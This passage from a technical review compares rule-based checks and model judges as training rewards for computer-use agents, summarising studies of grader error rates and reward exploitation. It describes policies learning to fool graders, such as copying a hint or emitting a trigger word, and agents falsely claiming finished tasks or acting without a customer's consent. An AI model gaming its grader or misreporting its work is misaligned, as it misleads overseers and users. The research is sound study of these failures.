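Each s is the direction in the model's parameter space that raises the probability of its group of responses fastest. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. In the shop, training that rewards short, efficient conversations could make leakage positive, since it removes both pointless lookups and the request for consent. The second term is never negative and, with the directions fixed, it grows with h.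 Accepted errors therefore tend to make further accepted errors more likely, unless leakage is negative enough to outweigh this term.

Real success can fall while the score rises. If the share of accepted runs rises from 50% to 60% while the share of errors among them rises from 20% to 40%, real success drops from 40% to 36%. In simple simulated tasks, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted responses. At 10%, the score and real success rose together. At 30%, real success rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

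They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint would pass. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mixture of examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the grader, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

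A grader that never rejects a correct answer cannot have a negative J. If the model began with the proportions in its examples, J started at about 0.57, and it fell below 0.01 by the end. Success collapsed even though J stayed above zero throughout. Moya and colleagues designed the task to make the shortcut easy to find, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. It shows that a positive J does not prevent such a collapse once errors depend on what the policy does.

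An error's effect also depends on how likely the policy is to find it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted false positives in arithmetic tasks. When any answer containing the word "python" passed, real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When answers opening with "Certainly" passed, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A planted error that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the policy gained too little from it. The loss depended on how much the trigger raised the advantage and how often the untrained model already produced the trigger. Natural errors can also stay harmless. In Zhang's study of programming tests that passed some wrong programs, the share of these false passes did not grow over 800 training steps.

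An error rate measured before training can therefore mislead. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures at random causes minor problems on hard tasks, but one that wrongly passes only 1%, always because they contain the same phrase, could be much worse if the policy comes across that phrase. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet extended the kind of analysis in *Rate or Fate?* to exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues come close, but they analyze a simpler training rule and use GRPO only in their experiment.

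### Why finding these errors takes outside information

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no monitor that uses only the training logs can distinguish a policy that has learned the task from one that has learned to fool the grader. The logs contain the tasks, the runs, the grader's verdicts and anything computed from them, and all of these would be the same regardless of which accepted runs were actually correct. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the logs is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct runs.

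The proof allows for any possible definition of correct, including absurd ones. A person reading the lamp transcripts would notice the missing consent at once because they know the shop's rules. But this knowledge comes from outside the record, and the proof shows that a developer must add some of it.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted runs to find out whether each one really succeeded. From the audited errors, they compute the parameter change that would make such errors less likely. They then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate and add the rest to the ordinary update. Because this correction does not itself change the acceptance rate, any probability it takes from the errors has to go to correct runs. When the part affecting acceptance was left in, the correction at first reduced correct answers along with the errors.

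In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The method's guarantee, however, holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts would also be a lot of work. If a grader accepted half of Nemotron 3 Super's 1.2 million attempts, that would mean checking 150,000 runs. The audits would need a slower, more careful check or judge without the first grader's blind spots. Results from Egashira and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them, also suggest that occasional audits may not be enough. When a perfect grader was used at every tenth step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a full collapse took a perfect grader at every second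 step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Scores that express doubt

A judge can give the probability that a run succeeded instead of a pass or fail. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that this probability should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the runs it scores 0.8 are real successes, and that it should stay calibrated as the policy changes.

On the task with 2% success, only 14% of the runs the lenient judge passes are real successes. A calibrated version of the judge would score those runs 0.14 and the rejected ones about 0.005. The reward for a passed run would then match its chance of being a real success, whereas a plain pass would count as a full success.

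Plain GRPO would discard that information. Suppose a judge scores two runs at 0.52 and six at 0.50, barely distinguishing them. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, as if the first two runs had clearly succeeded and the rest had clearly failed. Agnihotri and Kapoor only subtract the mean, which gives +0.015 and −0.005. Uncertain judgements then change the policy very little, but learning is slow on tasks where the judge is rarely confident.

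They tested this with a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. The judge's calibration error, the average distance between its stated probabilities and the actual success rates, was 0.074 over 25,600 answers from the model in training. The error was 0.141 when they read the probabilities from the same underlying model's ordinary output. Training with the judge's rewards raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key reached 76.9%, and random rewards added only 0.65 points.

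This is a good result for a judge that never saw the correct answers, but both researchers work for the company that built the judge, and the judge was far larger than the policy it scored. They saw no reward hacking, but they trained for 100 steps, and DeepSeek's researchers found hacking only when they trained for longer on a learned reward.

Calibration also depends on which runs the judge sees, and can break down as training changes those runs. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that it was already weaker on problems that the untrained model mostly failed, where the judge's average score was 0.28 but the true success rate was 0.17. Such overestimates matter because false positives do the most damage on hard problems. Training on those problems with the judge still raised benchmark accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant.

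## Measurements: how often checks and judges disagree with people

The theory treats a grader's error rates as known. To measure them, researchers collect finished runs, have people label which ones succeeded, and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. Every grader scores the same runs, so differences in their error rates can't come from differences in what the agents did.

Most of these studies report precision and recall. Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, so a grader with low precision rewards many failures. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of successful runs that the grader passes. When it is low, many successful runs get no reward.

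### Web tasks: strict rules and lenient judges

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs on 351 web tasks from five benchmarks, each with its own programmatic checks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use private copies of shops, forums and similar sites. AssistantBench uses the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a business software platform. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

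Six researchers who study web agents labelled the runs. They reviewed each agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, then recorded whether it had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o runs on WebArena and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. So about 16 of every 100 runs they passed were failures, and they rejected about 44 of every 100 successful runs. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

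How much low recall harms training depends on why the rule rejects good runs. An agent trained on the park question could learn to reply with the bare name, because runs that happened to do so would pass, and it would lose nothing important. But if the stored answer were wrong, the agent could only pass by giving that wrong answer.

Low recall can also put agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rule-based checks (29.5% against 25.6%), but a lower one under human labels (33.3% against 42.3%).

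The rules' precision was 100% on WorkArena's basic office tasks but 25% on AssistantBench's open web searches. The overall precision of 83.8% therefore applies to this particular mixture of rules, and a developer can't assume a new check will be as precise.

Lù and colleagues gave the same runs to 12 judges. None had precision above 70%, but all had recall above 71%. The most precise, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, was a GPT-4o judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions along with a text description of the final page.

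Other teams have since tested newer judges on these runs. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built WebJudge, which works in three steps. A model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps only the relevant ones. Finally, it uses those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent met the requirements. Wan and colleagues tested SeekJudge-9B, the small open model they trained to examine one screenshot at a time, and CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once.

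The table converts the reported precision and recall into counts, assuming that 300 of 1,000 runs actually succeed. This is close to the average success rate that people found on the three largest benchmarks. The last column gives J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes passed (of 300) | Failures passed (of 700) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
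| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 168 | 32 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 249 | 108 | 0.68 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 143 | 31 | 0.43 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | 161 | 53 | 0.46 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 238 | 83 | 0.67 |

The rules and the GPT-4o judge each make about 160 mistakes per 1,000 runs, but the rules mostly reject successes and the judge mostly passes failures. The rules reject 132 successes and pass 32 failures, while the judge rejects 51 successes and passes 108 failures. The judge has the higher J, and would at any true success rate below about one half. The rules could still give the better reward on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, because passed failures do more harm there.

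WebJudge with o4-mini nearly matches the rules' precision, but it rejects more than half of the successful runs and has the lowest J in the table. SeekJudge-9B has about the same J as the GPT-4o judge, but it passes fewer failures and rejects more successes. On these runs, the newer judges have changed the balance between the two kinds of error more than they have reduced errors overall.

Supporters also hope that judges will notice lapses that no rule covers, such as the missing consent in the lamp shop. Early results are poor. Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. Given a text description of the final page, the judge caught 71% of the runs that people had flagged, but only 7% of its flags were correct. A penalty based on those flags would mostly punish harmless runs. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model,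 so a current judge might do much better.

### Software tests that reject correct work

In software, the check is usually a set of tests that the agent's code must pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 tasks in which agents fix real problems in existing projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

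OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed to solve them. Faulty tests are most likely to turn up among such tasks, because a bad test makes a task look hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least about 16% of all 500 are faulty.

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, were broken. This estimate covers the whole set, not only the tasks that models tend to fail, so it is closer to an overall rate. OpenAI evaluates its own models on these tasks, so it has a reason to look for faults that excuse the models' failures. Both figures would be more convincing if another group reached them independently.

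The audits count faulty tasks, while AgentRewardBench counts wrongly scored runs, so the percentages are not comparable. If a flawed test rejects every correct approach, all runs in a GRPO group fail, which wastes computing power but does not harm the policy. A test that rejects only some correct approaches is worse, because training pushes the agent towards the ones it accepts.

### Judges that accept unfinished work

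In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents operating websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The judges included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. The team wrote new tasks instead of reusing a benchmark, so that faulty tasks would not distort the comparison. Three people labelled each run separately, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

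Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions along with the last five screenshots. The table shows some of the results, including those for OS-Shepherd-9B, a judge the team trained. J is calculated from the reported rates. The hard set contains 284 runs, of which 70% are failures. The annotators had disagreed about most of the runs in this set.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | J | J on the hard set |
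|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human labels on 89.7% of runs, the highest score. Sun and colleagues treat about 90% as the usual bar for a training reward. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, any positive J is enough when errors are random, but the errors here were far from random. In two-thirds of all the mistakes, the judge accepted an incomplete task, and this was the most common mistake for every judge.

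Lù and colleagues describe examples of such mistakes. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then said it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim. These are real cases of the problem in run 7 of the lamp shop example, where the agent called no tool but told the customer that her money was on its way.

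Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying more on the agent's text than on the screen. To test this, they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the judge's input. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number from one to sixteen moved it by two or three points with no clear trend.

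The experiment supports this explanation only in part. Most of the useful text was the record of actions, which is legitimate evidence of what the agent did. Removing the reasoning alone caused a drop of just 1.8 points. The tests with fewer screenshots also still gave the judge at least one. A more direct test would add a false claim of success to failed runs and count how many verdicts changed.

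Xue and colleagues found a related problem on live websites. People labelled runs by six agents on 300 tasks across 136 sites, with at least two annotators for each task. An older judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark, reads the agent's final reply as well as the screenshots. With GPT-4o, it agreed with people 73.9% of the time. The team traced many of its false positives to replies that described things the agent had not done or seen. WebJudge ignores the final reply and agreed with people 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. It also selects screenshots more carefully, so ignoring the reply can't explain all of the improvement.

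These agreement rates make the judges look more accurate than they are. Four of the six agents succeeded in only about 30% of their runs, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people about 70% of the time on those agents. J avoids this problem because it would be zero for such a judge.

On the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, which is what a judge would get by failing every run. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures. These runs are not typical, since the team selected them for difficulty, but many are failures that read like successes. A policy trained against a judge will tend to produce more of the failures the judge accepts, so its later runs could come to resemble the hard set more than the full set.

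### Making judges stricter and steadier

Training can correct some of the leniency. Sun and colleagues collected a much larger set of runs, had several strong judges score them, and kept only those on which nearly all the judges agreed. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nearly 100,000 of the resulting examples, then used reinforcement learning on cases where agents falsely claimed success. Before this training, the model caught 59.9% of failures and accepted 98.9% of successes. The trained model, OS-Shepherd-9B, caught 86.0% of failures but accepted only 86.6% of successes.

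Wan and colleagues also tested OS-Shepherd-9B on CUAStepBench, their own set of 278 tasks, chosen because the screenshots did not clearly show the outcome. The model had 74.2% precision and 63.4% recall. It is still a useful judge of such cases, though roughly a quarter of the runs it passed were failures.

In OSReward, a majority vote among the top three judges gained only about one point over the best single judge, because strong judges tend to make mistakes on the same runs. At least one judge in the pool had the right answer for 99% of runs, but it is hard to know which one.

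A stricter voting rule may work better. Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team built *CUARewardBench* (2025) from 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. People relabelled every run instead of relying on OSWorld's scripts, and found 139 successes and 133 failures. The team required judges with different prompts to all agree. With this rule, 89.8% of the runs they passed were successes and 93.3% of those they failed were failures. The runs were fairly short and moderately difficult, because the team left out runs with 25 or more steps and tasks that either no agent or nearly every agent had solved.

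Requiring judges to be unanimous is more practical in training than in testing, because a benchmark needs a verdict on every run, while a developer can discard the training runs on which the judges split. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of their runs this way. However, the discarded runs are likely to be the difficult ones, which may be the ones the agent most needs to learn from.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on identical input, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. This hardly affects an average over a thousand runs, but it matters more in a GRPO group of eight, where one changed verdict can make otherwise identical scores differ and produce a training update based on noise.

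The most accurate judges are also expensive. Judging all 1,019 runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $45. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run, with 200 updates of 256 attempts each, would need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 or $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

### When a rule and a judge disagree

Another way to compare graders is to look only at the runs where they disagree. Wan and colleagues did this in their blind re-check, in which people sided with a judge more often than with the rules. The judge, based on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored about 1,000 runs from a benchmark whose labels come from rules, and it disagreed with the rules on 71.

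The result favours the judge on the disputed runs but also suggests that these rules were mostly sound. Even if the rules had been wrong in all 71 cases, that would be about 7% of the runs, compared with roughly 16% for the rules in the AgentRewardBench table.

The review could not find errors that both graders made. Run 2 in the lamp shop, where the agent cancelled the order without asking, would pass the database check and might well pass a judge that had not seen the shop's rules. If it passed both, the human reviewer would never see it. The true error rates of both graders may therefore be higher than the 71 disagreements suggest.

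The judge in this comparison was also unusually expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that it cost about a hundred times as much per run as SeekJudge. Few developers could afford to score every attempt in a large training run with it, but developers could still use it to look for faulty rules before training.

Sun and colleagues found much more disagreement on desktop tasks, where even the best judges differed from existing benchmarks' own checks on roughly a quarter of the verdicts. On mobile tasks, agreement was close to 90%. They think lenient judges explain much of the desktop disagreement, particularly on long runs and tasks that are hard to check, but accept that some of the benchmarks' checks are wrong. Measuring how much each contributed would require new human labels for those runs.

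### How far these measurements carry

Human labels contain errors too. In OSReward, any two annotators agreed on a run 83.3% of the time before the senior review. When reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set, they found that 18, or about 5%, had the wrong label. On CUAStepBench, a human expert who judged the runs had a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 84.1% against the official labels. The Codex judge had higher precision (87.2%) but lower recall (70.3%). When judges are this close to individual people in accuracy, a small difference between two judges may reflect mistakes in the labels.

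The studies also define success differently. Lù and colleagues recorded side effects separately, so an agent that bought the right item and several others could still count as successful. *CUARewardBench* counted harmful side effects as failures. Sun and colleagues failed any answer that the agent had not found or confirmed through the website or software, even if it was correct. The same verdict on the same run could therefore be correct in one study and wrong in another, which makes it risky to compare the studies' error rates.

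Benchmark checks may also be a poor guide to the checks that developers write for training. Benchmark authors often have to score whatever tasks they consider realistic, while a developer can choose tasks with one clear outcome, tell the agent which answer format to use, and drop any task whose check proves unreliable. WorkArena's perfect precision suggests how well such checks can work. But a developer who needs tens of thousands of checks can't examine each as closely as Yao and colleagues examined their 115 shop tasks.

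The judges in OSReward could not use tools, so they could not open the saved file or search the order history to check the agent's claim. A developer who controls the environment can give a judge that access. The error rates from these studies therefore apply to judges that only read a record of the run, and a judge that can inspect the result might accept fewer unfinished tasks.

The main limitation of these comparisons for training is that none of the agents had trained against the graders, so their mistakes were ordinary ones rather than ones they had learned would pass. Moya and colleagues' digit task showed how quickly a policy can find errors that a grader misses, so a developer has to repeat the measurement on new runs as the policy changes.

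## Training experiments with computer-use agents

Finding out which grader produces a better agent requires training copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the reward, and testing the trained copies on new tasks. The graders' error rates on finished runs can't replace this experiment. Wan and colleagues published one in July 2026 that compared the rules that come with OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, with their own judge, SeekJudge-9B.

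### Replacing the rule with a judge

The experiments used two models: UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a specialist in operating screens, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. The tasks came from three OSWorld domains: the Chrome browser (23 training and 23 test tasks), the presentation program Impress (24 training and 23 test), and the operating system itself (12 training and 12 test). Each model was trained separately on each domain for 75 steps of GRPO, with eight runs per task.

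The team repeated this training with four rewards: the rule, which is a 1 or 0 from OSWorld's scripts; SeekJudge's score; and pass-or-fail verdicts from two other judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among four model agents. One picks out the milestones in a run, another checks each milestone, a third looks for gaps in the evidence, and the last gives the verdict.

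The team used OSWorld's rules to determine whether each test run had succeeded, regardless of the reward used in training. They ran each test set three times after every 15 training steps and averaged all the results, so the figures reflect performance throughout training, not just at the end.

| Model and domain | Rule | SeekJudge | CUAJudge | OS-Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Chrome | 12.8% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
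| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Impress | 30.4% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, operating system | 25.6% | 28.9% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B, average** | 22.9% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Chrome | 14.5% | 20.6% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Impress | 49.3% | 50.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, operating system | 26.7% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B, average** | 30.2% | 31.6% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

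(Five of the Impress figures follow from the published averages.)

Training with SeekJudge beat training with OSWorld's rules in five of the six settings, by 3.3 points on average. The rules did better on operating-system tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B. SeekJudge's lead is more impressive because OSWorld's rules also graded the tests, and the other agents had been trained to satisfy them.

The rival judges did about as well as the rule with UI-TARS-1.5-7B and clearly worse with Qwen3-VL-8B. The experiment therefore favours one particular judge rather than judges in general, and the people who built that judge also ran the experiment.

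On the training tasks, by contrast, the rule-based reward produced the highest success rate in all six settings. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its average was about 47%, compared with 39% for SeekJudge. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages were about 56% and 49%.

### Why the judge might have taught more

Agents that do best on their training tasks and less well on new ones have probably overfitted, and this experiment made overfitting likely by repeating each task many times. If each of the 75 steps used eight tasks, every Chrome or Impress task came up about 25 times and every operating-system task about 50 times. An agent that repeats a task that often can learn details that no other task needs. It can also learn the exact form of result that the task's script accepts, such as the bare name of the park in Maine.

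If overfitting is the cause, the rule's disadvantage should shrink when developers train on thousands of different tasks. The experiment had 59 training tasks, which is too few to test this.

SeekJudge's reward also carries more information than a 1 or 0. The judge marks each run on seven scales from 0 to 100, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how strong the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model, the calibrator, turns five of these marks into one score for the run. The judge also sorts every step into one of nine classes. Completing part of the task is worth +0.15, an ordinary useful step is worth 0, and a harmful action or a false claim of completion is worth −0.15. The reward is then

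reward = run score + 2 × average step score

A ten-step run with two completed parts and eight ordinary steps gains 2 × 0.30 / 10 = 0.06. This bonus is small, but it can separate runs that all failed. The rule alone gives all those runs 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

To find out how much the extra detail mattered, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Impress with simpler versions of the reward.

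| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score plus step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

The yes-or-no version of SeekJudge already beat the rule by 5.5 points, so finer scores can't explain SeekJudge's whole lead. The continuous score alone did slightly worse than the yes-or-no version, and adding step scores to the continuous score then raised the result by 5.2 points.

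Chance could account for some of these differences. Scores from repeated runs of the same training had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gap between the yes-or-no and continuous versions is smaller than that. The team also ran this test in the setting where SeekJudge's lead over the rule was largest, so the versions might compare differently in other settings.

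Another variant gave each step its own score instead of sharing the average across the run. In principle, the policy can then learn which steps to repeat. Test success changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points across the three domains with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 points with Qwen3-VL-8B. Both large changes were in the operating-system domain, which has 12 test tasks, so a single task is worth 8.3 points. Either the variant helps one model and harms the other in that domain, or results there vary by much more than 2 points between training runs.

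### How firm the lead is

Wan and colleagues put the standard error of the 3.3-point average lead at 1.15 points, which makes the lead about 2.9 standard errors. This is slightly short of the 3.2 or so that the usual 5% test requires here. The threshold is higher than usual because they estimated the spread from only three pairs of repeated runs, which leaves the standard error itself uncertain.

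SeekJudge's lead also differed between the two models: it was 5.1 points on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 1.5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. By the same calculation, the standard error for one model's average over three domains is about 1.6 points, so the first lead is about three standard errors and the second could be due to chance. Read cautiously, these results suggest that SeekJudge did at least about as well as the rule on these tasks, and perhaps better.

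Both models were tested on the same 58 tasks, and a different set might have given a different result. The rule-trained agents were still improving over the 75 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Another complication is that the team fitted SeekJudge's calibrator to labels from OSWorld's rules, the same rules SeekJudge was being compared with. The labels covered about 1,000 runs by the untrained models in these three domains. The calibrator sees only five marks per run and not the task, so it can hardly memorise answers, but it can learn how much weight the rules effectively give each mark.

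The team therefore repeated the Impress training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a different calibrator, fitted on AgentRewardBench, their own CUAStepBench and a third collection of labelled runs. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% with the original calibrator and 30.4% with the rule, so most of the lead in that setting remained. However, the third collection came from Li and colleagues, who had included OSWorld runs and labelled them with OSWorld's rules. The new calibrator therefore still used some rule-made labels, though not those collected for this experiment. Calibration also gave SeekJudge an advantage over CUAJudge and OS-Themis, whose plain verdicts were not calibrated.

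### When the policy learns what the judge accepts

The experiment also measured exploitation, which the studies of finished runs could not do. The reward used for training and OSWorld's rules each scored every training run by Qwen3-VL-8B. If a policy learns to satisfy a judge without doing the task, its pass rate should rise faster under the judge than under the rules. The table shows the change over 75 steps in percentage points, averaged over the three domains. The last two columns give the pass rate under the judge minus the pass rate under the rules.

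| Training reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rule's pass rate | Difference at the start | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge's scores rose rapidly during training, but the improvement measured by the rule was only about a sixth as large. At the start, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the rule, so a developer who checked it before training would have found it rather strict. By the end, it passed 17.7 points more than the rule. The judge had not changed, so the shift came from changes in the runs. The theory of exploitable errors predicts this pattern. Test success was also lower after training with CUAJudge than after training with the rule.

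For SeekJudge, the unconfirmed part of the rise was 4.2 points. Some of that may be real success that the rules wrongly rejected, as in the blind re-check described earlier. Rule errors may also explain some of the unconfirmed rise for CUAJudge, though it's hard to believe that they explain 25 points. People would have to label runs from the end of training to determine how much of each unconfirmed rise is exploitation.

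OS-Themis shows the drawback of a strict judge. It passed far fewer runs than the rule throughout, and the policy found little to exploit, but the policy also improved least. Li and colleagues made it strict on purpose. On their own collection of runs, adding the agent that looks for gaps in the evidence raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. They kept the agent because they expected false positives to do more harm in training than false negatives.

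Training lasted only 75 steps. With eight tasks per step and eight attempts per task, each policy made about 4,800 attempts, a tiny fraction of the total for Nemotron 3 Super. SeekJudge's excess over the rule grew during training, and 75 steps are too few to show whether it would have levelled off.

### An earlier comparison with a different kind of rule

Wan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to train with a judge in place of an environment's own rules and compare the two. Whether they were first depends on what counts as a rule, because *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had compared judged and rule-based rewards for web agents two months earlier, with a rule that works differently.

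PRO-CUA rewards single actions instead of whole runs. The current policy first browses live websites, and the system saves each situation the policy encounters. The policy then proposes several actions for each saved situation, such as clicking a button or typing a search, but the system doesn't carry them out. A judge assesses whether each action would help, using the screenshot with a mark where any click would land. GRPO compares the proposals with one another.

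The competing rule counted the actions recorded in successful runs as correct answers. It rewarded a proposed action that matched the recorded one in type, target and text. Training used the same situations for both rewards, all from successful runs, so that a recorded action was always available.

| Reward | Success on WebVoyager tasks |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.5% |
| Matching the recorded action | 34.7% |
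| Judge, Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6% |
| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 36.8% |

The judges outperformed this rule by about two points, but the rule doesn't check whether the agent completed the task. It penalizes any route to the goal that differs from the recorded run, such as using a site's search box instead of a menu. The result is therefore little evidence of how judges compare with a script that checks the final state.

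The test grader may also have favoured the judges. GPT-5 decided which test runs succeeded, and if language models tend to accept the same plausible failures, an agent trained with one model as judge could score well with another as grader without completing the tasks. In the OSWorld experiment, any such grader bias favoured the rule.

As judges, GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, yet the agents trained with them performed almost equally well. He et al. suggest that GRPO's comparison within a group cancels differences in strictness. This works when a judge is equally lenient toward every proposal, but not when it rates the worse of two actions higher. The result is still encouraging for developers with small budgets, because the 4-billion-parameter judge was no larger than the agents in the study.

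PRO-CUA's judge also rates each action before its consequences are known, a clear case of the "prejudgement" that Silver and Sutton object to. The agent still improved by about nine points on these tasks. But their objection is about how far an agent can eventually improve, and ten rounds of training on everyday web tasks don't test that.

### Training on a judge alone

Most other experiments trained agents on a judge's scores but did not train matching agents on a rule. In *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), one model invented desktop and phone tasks and another judged the attempts. Li and colleagues used OS-Themis to train phone agents on 96 generated tasks. Kar and colleagues trained web agents on recorded and generated sites. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used live sites, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

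| Experiment | Test and its grader | Compared with | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, UI-TARS-7B-DPO | OSWorld, rules | Same model untrained, 17.7% | 20.2% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld, rules | Same model untrained, 47.6%; two other judges, 50.0% and 51.7% | 54.7% |
| Kar and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Online-Mind2Web, a judge | Same model untrained, 28.6% | 39.2% |
| OpenWebRL, a 4-billion-parameter model | Online-Mind2Web, a judge | Other agents with different training | 67.0% |

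The first two rows are more informative than the rest because the agents were trained only on rewards from a judge but evaluated with rules. These agents must have learned more than how to get high scores from a judge. But the rows include no agent trained on rule-based rewards, so the results can't show whether such an agent would have learned more.

The web results are harder to interpret. A judge graded the agents in testing as well as in training. Both teams also trained their models on demonstrations selected by a judge before starting reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain. OpenWebRL's comparison with other agents doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents also differ in model, data and software.

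Yang and colleagues list the rewards that earlier web-agent projects used. Projects that trained on the open web used judges, while those that trained on simulated or self-hosted sites mostly used rules, because the developers controlled the sites. This split helps explain why direct comparisons are rare. A fair comparison needs tasks on which both rewards work, and few teams have a reason to set up both.

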